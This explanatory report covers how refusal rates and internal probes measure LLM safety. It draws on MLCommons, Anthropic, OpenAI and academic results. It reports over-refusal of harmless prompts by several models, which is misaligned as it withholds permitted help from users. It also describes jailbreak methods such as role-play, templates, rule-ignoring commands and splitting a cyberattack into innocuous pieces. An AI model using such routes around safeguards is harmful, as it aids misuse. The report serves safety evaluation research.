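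Most of the gap between the two models' refusal rates comes from how readily each model refuses prompts in general. If SmolLM2 kept its d′ of 1.6 but refused 59% of the alarming harmless prompts, as Qwen did, the formula predicts it would refuse about 97% of the harmful ones. That is close to Qwen's 100%, even though SmolLM2 would be no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Similarly, in the August 2026 results, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused slightly more of StrongREJECT than Gemini 3 Flash (97.8% against 94.9%), so it would rank higher on a benchmark of harmful requests alone. But with OR-Bench-Hard as the harmless set, Gemini separated harmful from harmless prompts better, with a d′ of about 3.1 against 2.5 for Haiku. Haiku refused more because its threshold for refusing was much lower. The two sets come from different sources, so these d′ values describe only how well the models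 separate these particular prompts.

*RefusalBench* uses a simpler measure, subtracting the refusal rate for harmless biology prompts from the rate for dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and dangerous applications. This difference changes with the threshold even when d′ doesn't. For SmolLM2's alarming prompts, it is 54 points, and it would fall to about 38 in the hypothetical case above. A model also scores higher by refusing more dual-use requests, some of which come from people with good reasons to ask.

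Signal detection analysis suggests that Zhang and colleagues' strongest intervention to remove Qwen3.5-4B's reaction to alarming words mainly made the model less ready to refuse. Refusals fell from 88.6% to 67.1% on the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard and from 98.6% to 94.5% on the toxic set. Although the drop was much larger for harmless requests, d′ rose only from about 1.0 to 1.2, which could be chance, while c moved from −1.7 to −1.0.

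### What system prompts change

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer gives a model before the user's message. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether these instructions affect d′ or c. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They gave ten open models the 400 HarmBench requests and all 450 XSTest prompts under every system prompt, and gave three commercial models a small XSTest sample.

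The system prompts mainly changed the threshold for refusing, c. Its average was 0.30 when the prompts told models to put refusal first and 0.55 when they said to put answering first, and all 13 models had a lower c with the refusal-first prompts. At a typical d′ of 2.4, a model would refuse 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones when told to put refusal first, compared with 74% and 4% when told to put answering first. More explicit instructions also made models more willing to refuse, but their effect on d′ was too small to detect.

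The models differed widely in d′, from about 1.0 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the commercial models is unreliable, though, because it is based on 28 to 30 requests. Only eight requests in the sample shared by all 13 models were harmful, so a different response to one of them would change a model's refusal rate on them by 12.5 percentage points.

Gupta and Tanwisuth note that their d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, not whether a model recognises harm. They count clarifying questions and safe alternatives to what the user wanted as failures to refuse. This penalises models that handle harmful requests in those ways, as OpenAI has trained its models to do since GPT-5. An automatic judge sorted the replies without seeing the requests. It agreed with a human rater on only 69% of 105 replies, and most of the disagreements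 involved safe alternatives. The harmful requests also come mainly from HarmBench and the harmless ones entirely from XSTest, so d′ again includes any reaction to differences in style between the two sets.

The same measures would make rewording experiments more informative if researchers also reworded harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) found that models are inconsistent about those too, and may answer one phrasing but refuse a close paraphrase. Suppose that rewording cuts refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 80%. If refusals of harmless requests also fall, from 20% to 5%, d′ stays at about 2.5, and the model separates the two kinds of request as well as before but refuses less readily. If they stay at 20%, d′ falls to 1.7, and the rewording has made it harder for the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A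 benchmark of harmful requests alone would show the same 15-point drop in both cases.

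## Measurements inside the model

Refusal counts don't show whether a model failed to detect the harm in a reworded request or detected it and answered anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. Their most common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from those numbers whether the prompt is harmful. Probes often classify the prompts in familiar test sets almost perfectly, but much of that success comes from the style of the prompts.

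### How a probe works

A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. To train a probe, a researcher collects a few hundred prompts labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, and records the activations x at one layer and position, such as the last token. A program then finds weights w and an offset b for the formula

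score = w · x + b

so that harmful prompts tend to score above zero and harmless ones below. The model itself doesn't change. In the simplest version, w is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far a prompt's activations lie along it.

The usual measure of success is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of the function z, so an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a filter needs one, so a probe with a high AUC can still misclassify many prompts if its threshold is poorly chosen.

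A probe can learn any difference between the two sets of prompts it is trained on, even one unrelated to harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives an extreme example. In the copies of AdvBench and Alpaca it used, the prompts in one set ended with a full stop and those in the other hardly ever did. A classifier that looked only at the final punctuation separated the sets with an AUC above 0.99. A probe trained on the same prompts could do equally well without using any information about harm.

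### Probes that learned the style of the prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the test prompts came from the same sets as the training prompts. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions, and tested them on other sets. The probes flagged at most 31% of HarmBench requests and 43% of AdvBench requests as harmful, and some flagged almost none.

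The probes caught fewer of the AdvBench requests than random guessing, which would have caught half, so they must have learned something misleading. One plausible explanation is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would classify AdvBench requests as harmless, because they are commands.

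Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers that only counted words and short phrases. These sorted the familiar sets with 84% to 100% accuracy, usually above 95%. This shows that the sets were too easy to reveal whether a probe had found anything deeper than wording. The probes didn't necessarily rely on words, since two methods can reach the same answer in different ways.

In a more direct test, the researchers kept each prompt's sentence pattern but had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with harmless words that looked or sounded similar. For example, "How to pick a lock" might become "How to pick a sock". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. For the last two columns, the correct answer is always "harmless".

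| Model | Original prompts | Harmless words, same pattern | Harmless version, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points on every set tested, because the probes still classified most of the harmless versions as malicious. Paraphrasing restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the probes had learned how harmful prompts are usually phrased. Xue and colleagues' model similarly learned to refuse the harmless remnants of harmful requests. Some of the substitutions probably produced odd sentences. Paraphrasing would have removed that oddness along with the usual phrasing, so the phrasing may not explain the whole effect.

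Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, using the original AdvBench and HarmBench requests as the harmful prompts and Alpaca and a similar set as the harmless ones. The models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly, so probes can fail on prompts that the model itself can classify. But word counting also separates sets like these, so the high scores don't show that the models relied on more than the wording.

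Llorente-Saguer's results seem to contradict the collapse on new datasets. After removing the final punctuation, Llorente-Saguer trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in 12 small models and found an average AUC between 0.96 and 0.98 on HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Part of the disagreement comes from the measure, since a badly placed threshold lowers accuracy but doesn't affect AUC. HarmBench and JailbreakBench also resemble AdvBench more closely than Wang and colleagues' training questions did, and both borrow from it.

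The results also suggest that style helped these probes. They separated all three harmful sets from XSTest slightly better than from Alpaca (0.998 against 0.992 for AdvBench), even though XSTest's harmless prompts sound dangerous and should be harder to tell from harmful requests. XSTest consists largely of questions, which may have made it easy to distinguish from sets of commands.

### When removing words reverses the ranking

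*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports an even larger drop. Probes separated malicious from harmless prompts perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but their AUC fell below 0.10 after the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label. The paper concludes that the probes relied on vocabulary rather than on the user's intent.

Lost information alone can't explain an AUC below 0.10, because a probe with no useful information would score about 0.5. Below 0.10, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a malicious one more than 90% of the time, so reversing its answers would make it a very good classifier. The deletions may have left the malicious prompts with fewer alarming words than the harmless ones, in which case a probe that counted alarming words would rank the two kinds backwards. Or the deletions might have damaged the malicious prompts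 in some other way that lowered their scores. Either way, the removed words clearly mattered, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the probe depended on them.

Probes for other behaviours show smaller losses. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, also from ICML 2026, covers sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the text that revealed the behaviour lowered the AUC by 8 to 38 points, where 100 is a perfect score.

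### Prompts that word matching can't sort

A fairer test uses harmful and harmless prompts with the same alarming words, as XSTest does. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026), Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, and each test used a type of prompt missing from the training data. Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the text alone, then tested both the probes and the classifiers on OR-Bench, which was not used in training. The last column shows how many of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts each probe flagged as harmful.

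| Source of the score | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, every probe clearly beat the text-only classifier, so the activations contained information about harm that simple word matching missed. On OR-Bench, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama it was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Even allowing for OR-Bench's debatable labels, the probes were probably responding partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

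The thresholds also failed to carry over from XSTest to OR-Bench. Tsatsos set each one to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, but they caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. A count of how often a model "internally recognises" harm can therefore depend heavily on where the threshold is set.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, one harmful and one legitimate. A pair about locks might contrast breaking into a stranger's house with testing the locks on one's own. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled all 450 pairs by hand. Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca in five models separated AdvBench from XSTest with an AUC of at least 0.996, but their AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main group of 70 pairs.

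Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time, so the probes could still partly tell the two apart. But scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. At the original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones (69 of 70 for Llama). The same probes rarely flagged harmless XSTest prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 40% to 80% on those prompts. A good result on XSTest evidently depends on the probe's training, and it doesn't guarantee good decisions on closely matched requests.

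New probes that Schwarz trained on the matched pairs themselves recovered the distinction in all three models tested. The information had been in the activations, but the first probes, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, hadn't learned to use it. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept of harm.

A probe's performance also depends on where researchers read the activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about four points. In the two model families that clearly benefited, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". The instruction to classify seems to have made the information easier for a probe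 to use. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harm itself.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A reliable probe for harm doesn't show whether the model refuses because of what the probe detects. Zhao, Huang and colleagues argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that models represent whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it in different ways. They studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, comparing the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole input, which comes after the markers that chat software adds to show where the user's message ends. Removing those markers made the models refuse much less often, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at the markers.

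The informative prompts were harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless ones that they had refused. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the request, the activations for an answered harmful request resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the whole input, they resembled those for requests that the model answers. The activations for a refused harmless request resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for other refused requests at the second. Activations therefore seemed to group by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model would answer or refuse at the second.

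The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one to the activations for a harmless request made the models refuse it. Both could therefore have been refusal directions, so the researchers needed another test to tell them apart.

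For that test, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that judges the request harmful should now agree by answering "Certainly". The table shows the typical results they presented at the NeurIPS conference.

| Request | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
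| Harmless, such as baking a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction made the models refuse in ordinary use but say "Certainly" here. A signal that only produced refusals or only produced agreement would not do both. A change in how the model judges the request explains both results, which is good evidence that the direction affects something like a judgement of harm.

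The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for harmless requests as a sign that the model's judgement hadn't changed, but a direction that pushes the model towards negative words would also produce "No", even if its judgement had changed. For harmful requests, the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which literally means that the request could not cause harm. The researchers' explanation, that the direction triggers words used in refusals, is more plausible than that literal reading, but the test can't show that the judgement stayed the same.

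A reader raised a related objection when the researchers posted *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that answering "No" isn't a refusal, because a model that refused would decline to answer, so the refusal direction might not control refusal at all if it produces "No". The researchers replied that "refusal" mainly described the direction's effect, and that the direction may work in a shallow way, by prompting typical refusal words. They expected that, without the instruction to choose between two answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

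Later work supports a separation between the harm and refusal directions but shows that it varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and diverge most in the late ones. It reports the same general structure in five model families. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers could conclude that harm and refusal are a single signal.

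Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts designed to defeat safeguards weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of successful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But Chua and colleagues found that successful attacks can weaken either signal or both, and that one that rewrites the request weakened the harmfulness signal. The models' failures therefore don't all have the same cause, and some rewordings may prevent the model from detecting the harm as well as from refusing.

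### Whether refusals use what a probe finds

Some of the best probe results come from models that hardly refuse. Tsatsos trained the probes in the table on base models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as chat assistants. Llorente-Saguer tested "abliterated" models, from which other people had removed the refusal direction, and the AUC differed from the ordinary chat versions' by at most 0.003. The abliterated models still contained detectable information about harm, or about the style of harmful prompts, but it no longer led to refusals. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that refusal depends on the information the probe detects.

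*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing one direction from a model's activations doesn't test whether the model needs the information found there, because the same information may survive elsewhere and a newly trained probe might still find it. The paper covers simpler tasks, such as keeping track of nested brackets, but the same problem could affect a test that deletes the probe's direction to see whether refusals fall.

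Llorente-Saguer found something similar for harmful requests. A probe that used the last token of the input and one that combined all the tokens produced directions about 73 degrees apart in the same layer. Removing the last-token direction greatly weakened detection at the last token but changed the AUC of the all-token probe by no more than 0.02. If a model still refused after such a removal, it could be using the remaining information.

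Adding a direction to the model's activations, as Zhao and colleagues did, is better evidence that a signal can influence refusals. But it doesn't show that ordinary refusals depend on that signal, and the added signal may be stronger than any that a real prompt produces. Steering the model along the direction that Zhang and colleagues derived from alarming words also changed refusals, so more than one signal can have this effect.

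To find out why a rewording lowers a benchmark score, a researcher could measure the harmfulness signal for the original requests, the reworded ones, and harmless requests reworded in the same way. If the signal stayed high while refusals fell, the next step would be to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. If the signal fell too, but only for the harmful requests, the model's recognition of harm would depend on the wording. The researcher could then restore the signal artificially to test whether that is enough to bring the refusals back. Outsiders can run this experiment only on models whose activations they can access, which excludes the leading commercial models.

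## What benchmark bodies and developers report about released models

Developers publish refusal scores for their commercial models in system cards, the reports that accompany new releases. Benchmark organisations also test released models, mostly open ones. These reports cover newer models than most research papers do. Scores for larger and newer models generally fall only slightly when requests become less explicit, but role-play, academic framing and long conversations still cause failures.

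### The MLCommons comparison of plain and altered requests

In October 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a test that sends each model the same harmful requests in plain and altered form. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes results for eight open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

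The 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm, come from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts. Each had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of 12 models in a preliminary test. From these, the researchers favoured requests that most of the 12 had handled safely, and two reviewers picked short, direct ones. Because this selection excludes requests that every model refuses, the plain scores should make models look less safe than AdvBench scores do.

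Besides rewording, the alterations include role-play, fixed templates, structured formats, encodings, commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the text. The judge, a group of language models, gives every reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe, so a reply fails if it explains how to do something it condemns, or if it endorses the act without explaining anything.

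On average, 11.08% of replies to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% for the altered ones. Maple and colleagues call this 7.57 percentage point difference the resilience gap. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smallest models. If the overall figure gives all eight models equal weight, the gap for the other five must have averaged roughly zero. Three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies to the altered requests than to the plain ones.

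A negative gap could mean that a model resists these alterations. It could also mean that the model didn't understand them, that the judge couldn't read replies in unusual formats, or that the model refuses anything that looks like an attack. Testing the last explanation would require altering harmless requests in the same way, which the benchmark doesn't do. The 21-point average is also uncertain, because one of the three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, helped generate one of the alterations and select the most effective settings for all of them.

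Role-play and templates led to unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and structured formats 32.8%. Encodings, small textual changes and direct commands to ignore the rules did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, barely more than the plain requests. Similarly, in SORRY-Bench, persuasion had a much larger effect than changes of style.

The effect also varied by type of harm.

| Category | Gap in points | Unsafe replies, plain | Unsafe replies, altered |
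|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The models were safest on plain requests about violent crime and weapons, but these categories had the largest gaps, so a low rate on plain requests was a poor guide to the rate on altered ones. The plain figures rest on few replies. Each category had 24 requests to eight models, or 192 replies, so a rate of 1.56% represents three replies. But even if the true rate for violent crime were 4.5%, about the highest plausible with this many replies, the gap would still be about 12 points.

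Maple and colleagues attribute the large gaps to the models no longer recognising the altered requests. But the benchmark records only replies, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model can register harm internally and still comply.

### How reliable the MLCommons judge is

In a check against 859 replies labelled by people, the judge mislabelled 16.4% of harmful replies as safe and 37.9% of safe replies as harmful. Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the judge would then flag at least 37.9% of replies even from a perfectly safe model, and it flagged only 18.65% of replies to altered requests. The labelled replies came from a different group of models and only 15 requests, and may have included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

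Readers can't use the published error rates to correct the resilience gap. If the judge wrongly flags more replies to altered requests than to plain ones, part of the gap comes from the judge. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe-reply rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to rank models. Human labellers agreed well on the final verdict for an initial sample of 40 replies (0.88 on a measure of agreement), but a single person labelled most of the rest.

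### What MLCommons keeps private

MLCommons publishes the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and broad types of prompt alteration. It withholds the altered prompts, the exact methods, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. It also withholds each model's results by category of harm, partly because it can't yet give reliable margins of error for them. Authorised reviewers can see the underlying evidence.

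One reason for the secrecy is that working prompts would help people misuse a model. Another is that developers could train their models on published prompts, or tune replies to suit a known judge, raising their scores without making the models safer. However, the plain requests came from a public set. If a developer had trained a model on them but not on the altered versions, the plain score would look too good and the gap between the two scores would look larger.

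The need for secrecy also affects which models MLCommons can test. It chose open models partly to control who keeps the prompts, and partly because companies' terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. The previous version, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, included systems from leading vendors but gave the results without names. It reported an average gap of 19.8 points, but the requests, alterations, models and judge have all changed, so the fall to 7.57 doesn't show that models became safer. MLCommons also described the earlier judge's error rates as unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

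### Anthropic's harder test

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 gave harmless replies to 97.27% of plainly harmful requests and Claude Opus 4.1 to 98.76%. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported 99.64% across seven languages. Anthropic called the test saturated, meaning that models score so close to 100% that the test can hardly detect differences between them.

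Anthropic therefore created a harder version. It had a model write 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts for each of 14 policy areas, in English only. It then made the harmful requests less explicit and added academic framing or elaborate justifications to the harmless ones. The table compares the results with the English results on the older, handwritten test.

| Model | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, less explicit | Over-refusal, plain | Over-refusal, with justification |
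|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.82% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.72% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.40% | 1.60% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00% | 1.38% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

Making harmful requests less explicit hardly affected any of the models. Anthropic reports a slight drop for Opus 4.6, from 99.64% to 99.18%, but the first figure covers seven languages. In English alone, the model did slightly better on the harder test. The tests contain different requests, and the newer one leaves out explosives, so these small differences mean little. Anthropic gives one overall rate per model for the harder test and doesn't compare each rewritten request with its original.

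Anthropic's rewriting may also have been mild. In its published harmful example, the rewritten request no longer states its purpose but still contains several details that point to it. Golchin and Wetter's rewordings also moved requests to invented settings, which probably hid the purpose more thoroughly.

Rewording had a much larger effect on the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of those with justifications, compared with 0.04% in the plain English test. Anthropic found that it tended to treat a detailed backstory as a possible attempt to seem legitimate, whereas Opus 4.6 focused on the information requested. Sonnet's caution has some basis, because people with harmful aims do invent such stories. But Anthropic added justifications only to harmless prompts, so the results can't show whether Opus 4.6 is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just less cautious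 with both.

### Newer Claude models and their system prompts

Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored lower on plainly harmful requests than the older models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports harmless replies to 94.67% of these requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic had updated the test since Opus 4.6, so the lower score doesn't mean that the new model is less safe. The grading is also deliberately strict. In many failed replies, the model refused the explicit request and discouraged drug use, but gave practical details about reducing the risks.

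The 94.67% figure is for the model alone, as developers access it through Anthropic's programming interface (API). On claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot, a system prompt adds safety instructions. Anthropic tested both versions without its production filters.

| Model | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
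| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For every model, the claude.ai instructions reduced harmful answers and increased over-refusal. If harmless replies count as refusals, Claude Opus 5's d′ is about 4.9 on the API and 4.8 on claude.ai, so the instructions seem mainly to have lowered its threshold for refusing. That fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding about system prompts. A single refusal score for "Claude Fable 5.1" is ambiguous because its harmful-answer rate differs elevenfold between the API and claude.ai.

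Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts and found weaknesses to particular framings. The Opus 5 system card reports that failures were concentrated in requests presented as mockups, fiction or role-play. Fable 5.1 seemed somewhat more open than Claude Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate. For instance, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the request was called an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic gives no percentages for these observations, but they agree with the MLCommons finding that role-play is among the most effective alterations.

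Long conversations expose more failures than single requests. On the API, Claude Opus 5 gave harmless replies to 100% of single requests about child safety, but behaved appropriately throughout only 86% of conversations on the subject. For suicide and self-harm, the figures were 99.28% and 69%. Part of the difference comes from extra chances to fail, because a simulated user reveals or pursues its aim over several turns and one bad reply fails the whole conversation. The conversations also have their own grading rules. Still, the single-request score for child safety was already at its maximum and missed a weakness that was obvious in the conversations.

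### Tests by OpenAI and independent comparisons

OpenAI tests its models on requests from real traffic, which partly answers the complaint that benchmark prompts don't resemble what an attacker would write. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model handled difficult requests from users and human testers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless requests. It also reports safer handling of serious cases where the danger was clear from the context rather than from an explicit request.

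How OpenAI chose the requests matters for that comparison. If "challenging" means that earlier models had failed on them, a new model would probably do better even without any general improvement, because some of the earlier failures were due to chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies equally to refusals.

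Developers' own scores can't be compared with one another, because each company writes its own prompts and grading rules. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark applies the same public tests to models from several companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the benchmark's results as of November 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
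| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Five of the six models scored almost perfectly on SimpleSafetyTests, a short list of plainly harmful prompts, while scores on HarmBench still varied widely. A company that reported only its SimpleSafetyTests score could truthfully describe its model as nearly perfect. But neither score shows how rewording would affect the results, because the two tests contain different requests.

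The government institutes' joint exercise did compare the same requests across languages, but on models considerably older than those in the 2026 system cards.

### Filters outside the model

A filter separate from the model may stop a request, so that the user receives a refusal or no answer. Some filters instead pass the request to another model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answers some queries sent to Fable 5, particularly on sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for approved users, so one model can have two quite different refusal rates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar division for the versions released in November.

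*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks. The system flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, but recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the reply. A tester who saved only the replies would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. The same mistake could be serious in a rewording experiment, because the two replies would come from different models if the original wording triggered the switch and the reworded request didn't.

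Companies can also change a filter without releasing a new model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, about two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked riskier work such as virology. A refusal rate measured on biology prompts in June could therefore have been badly out of date by August.

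Tests with the filters on are still necessary because they show what a user would encounter. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known cyberattacks. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, the testers divided the work into pieces that seemed educational or defensive, and Anthropic says its policy permits each piece. Fable 5.1 never produced a complete attack alone, but four sessions led to one with help from a weaker model. The testers did more than reword the original request, since each piece asked for less, but their approach exposed a gap that requests stating the objective would have missed.

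### Whether published tests wear out

A developer has good reason to train a model to refuse published harmful requests. But after this training, those requests are no longer a fair sample of what the model hasn't seen. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks have almost no lasting value once developers can optimise for them.

Published rewordings can become less useful as tests in the same way once models are trained on them, as the fine-tuning on past-tense prompts showed. In a later test, a model might give hardly any harmful answers to past-tense questions but still give them when the requests are reworded differently. PsychoSafe's model may be an example, since it improved on SORRY-Bench but got worse at refusing the harmful questions in XSTest.

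The high scores of commercial models could come from leakage or from better training, and companies don't publish enough detail about their training data to settle which. Researchers could test for leakage by writing new requests that match the published ones in topic, aim and style. If a model refused 98% of the published requests but only 90% of the new ones, and people judged the two sets equally harmful, familiarity with the published set would be a likely cause. The same comparison would work for old and new rewordings.

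Private prompts are harder to train on, but they can also become less useful over time. Anthropic says it uses its saturated tests to find regressions and address them during training. Over several releases, this could fit the models to the tests even if no test prompt enters the training data. Outside testers also give a company their private prompts when they send them to its model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data-retention requirement. A safety tester with a private set of rewordings would likewise have to choose between running the test and keeping the prompts private.
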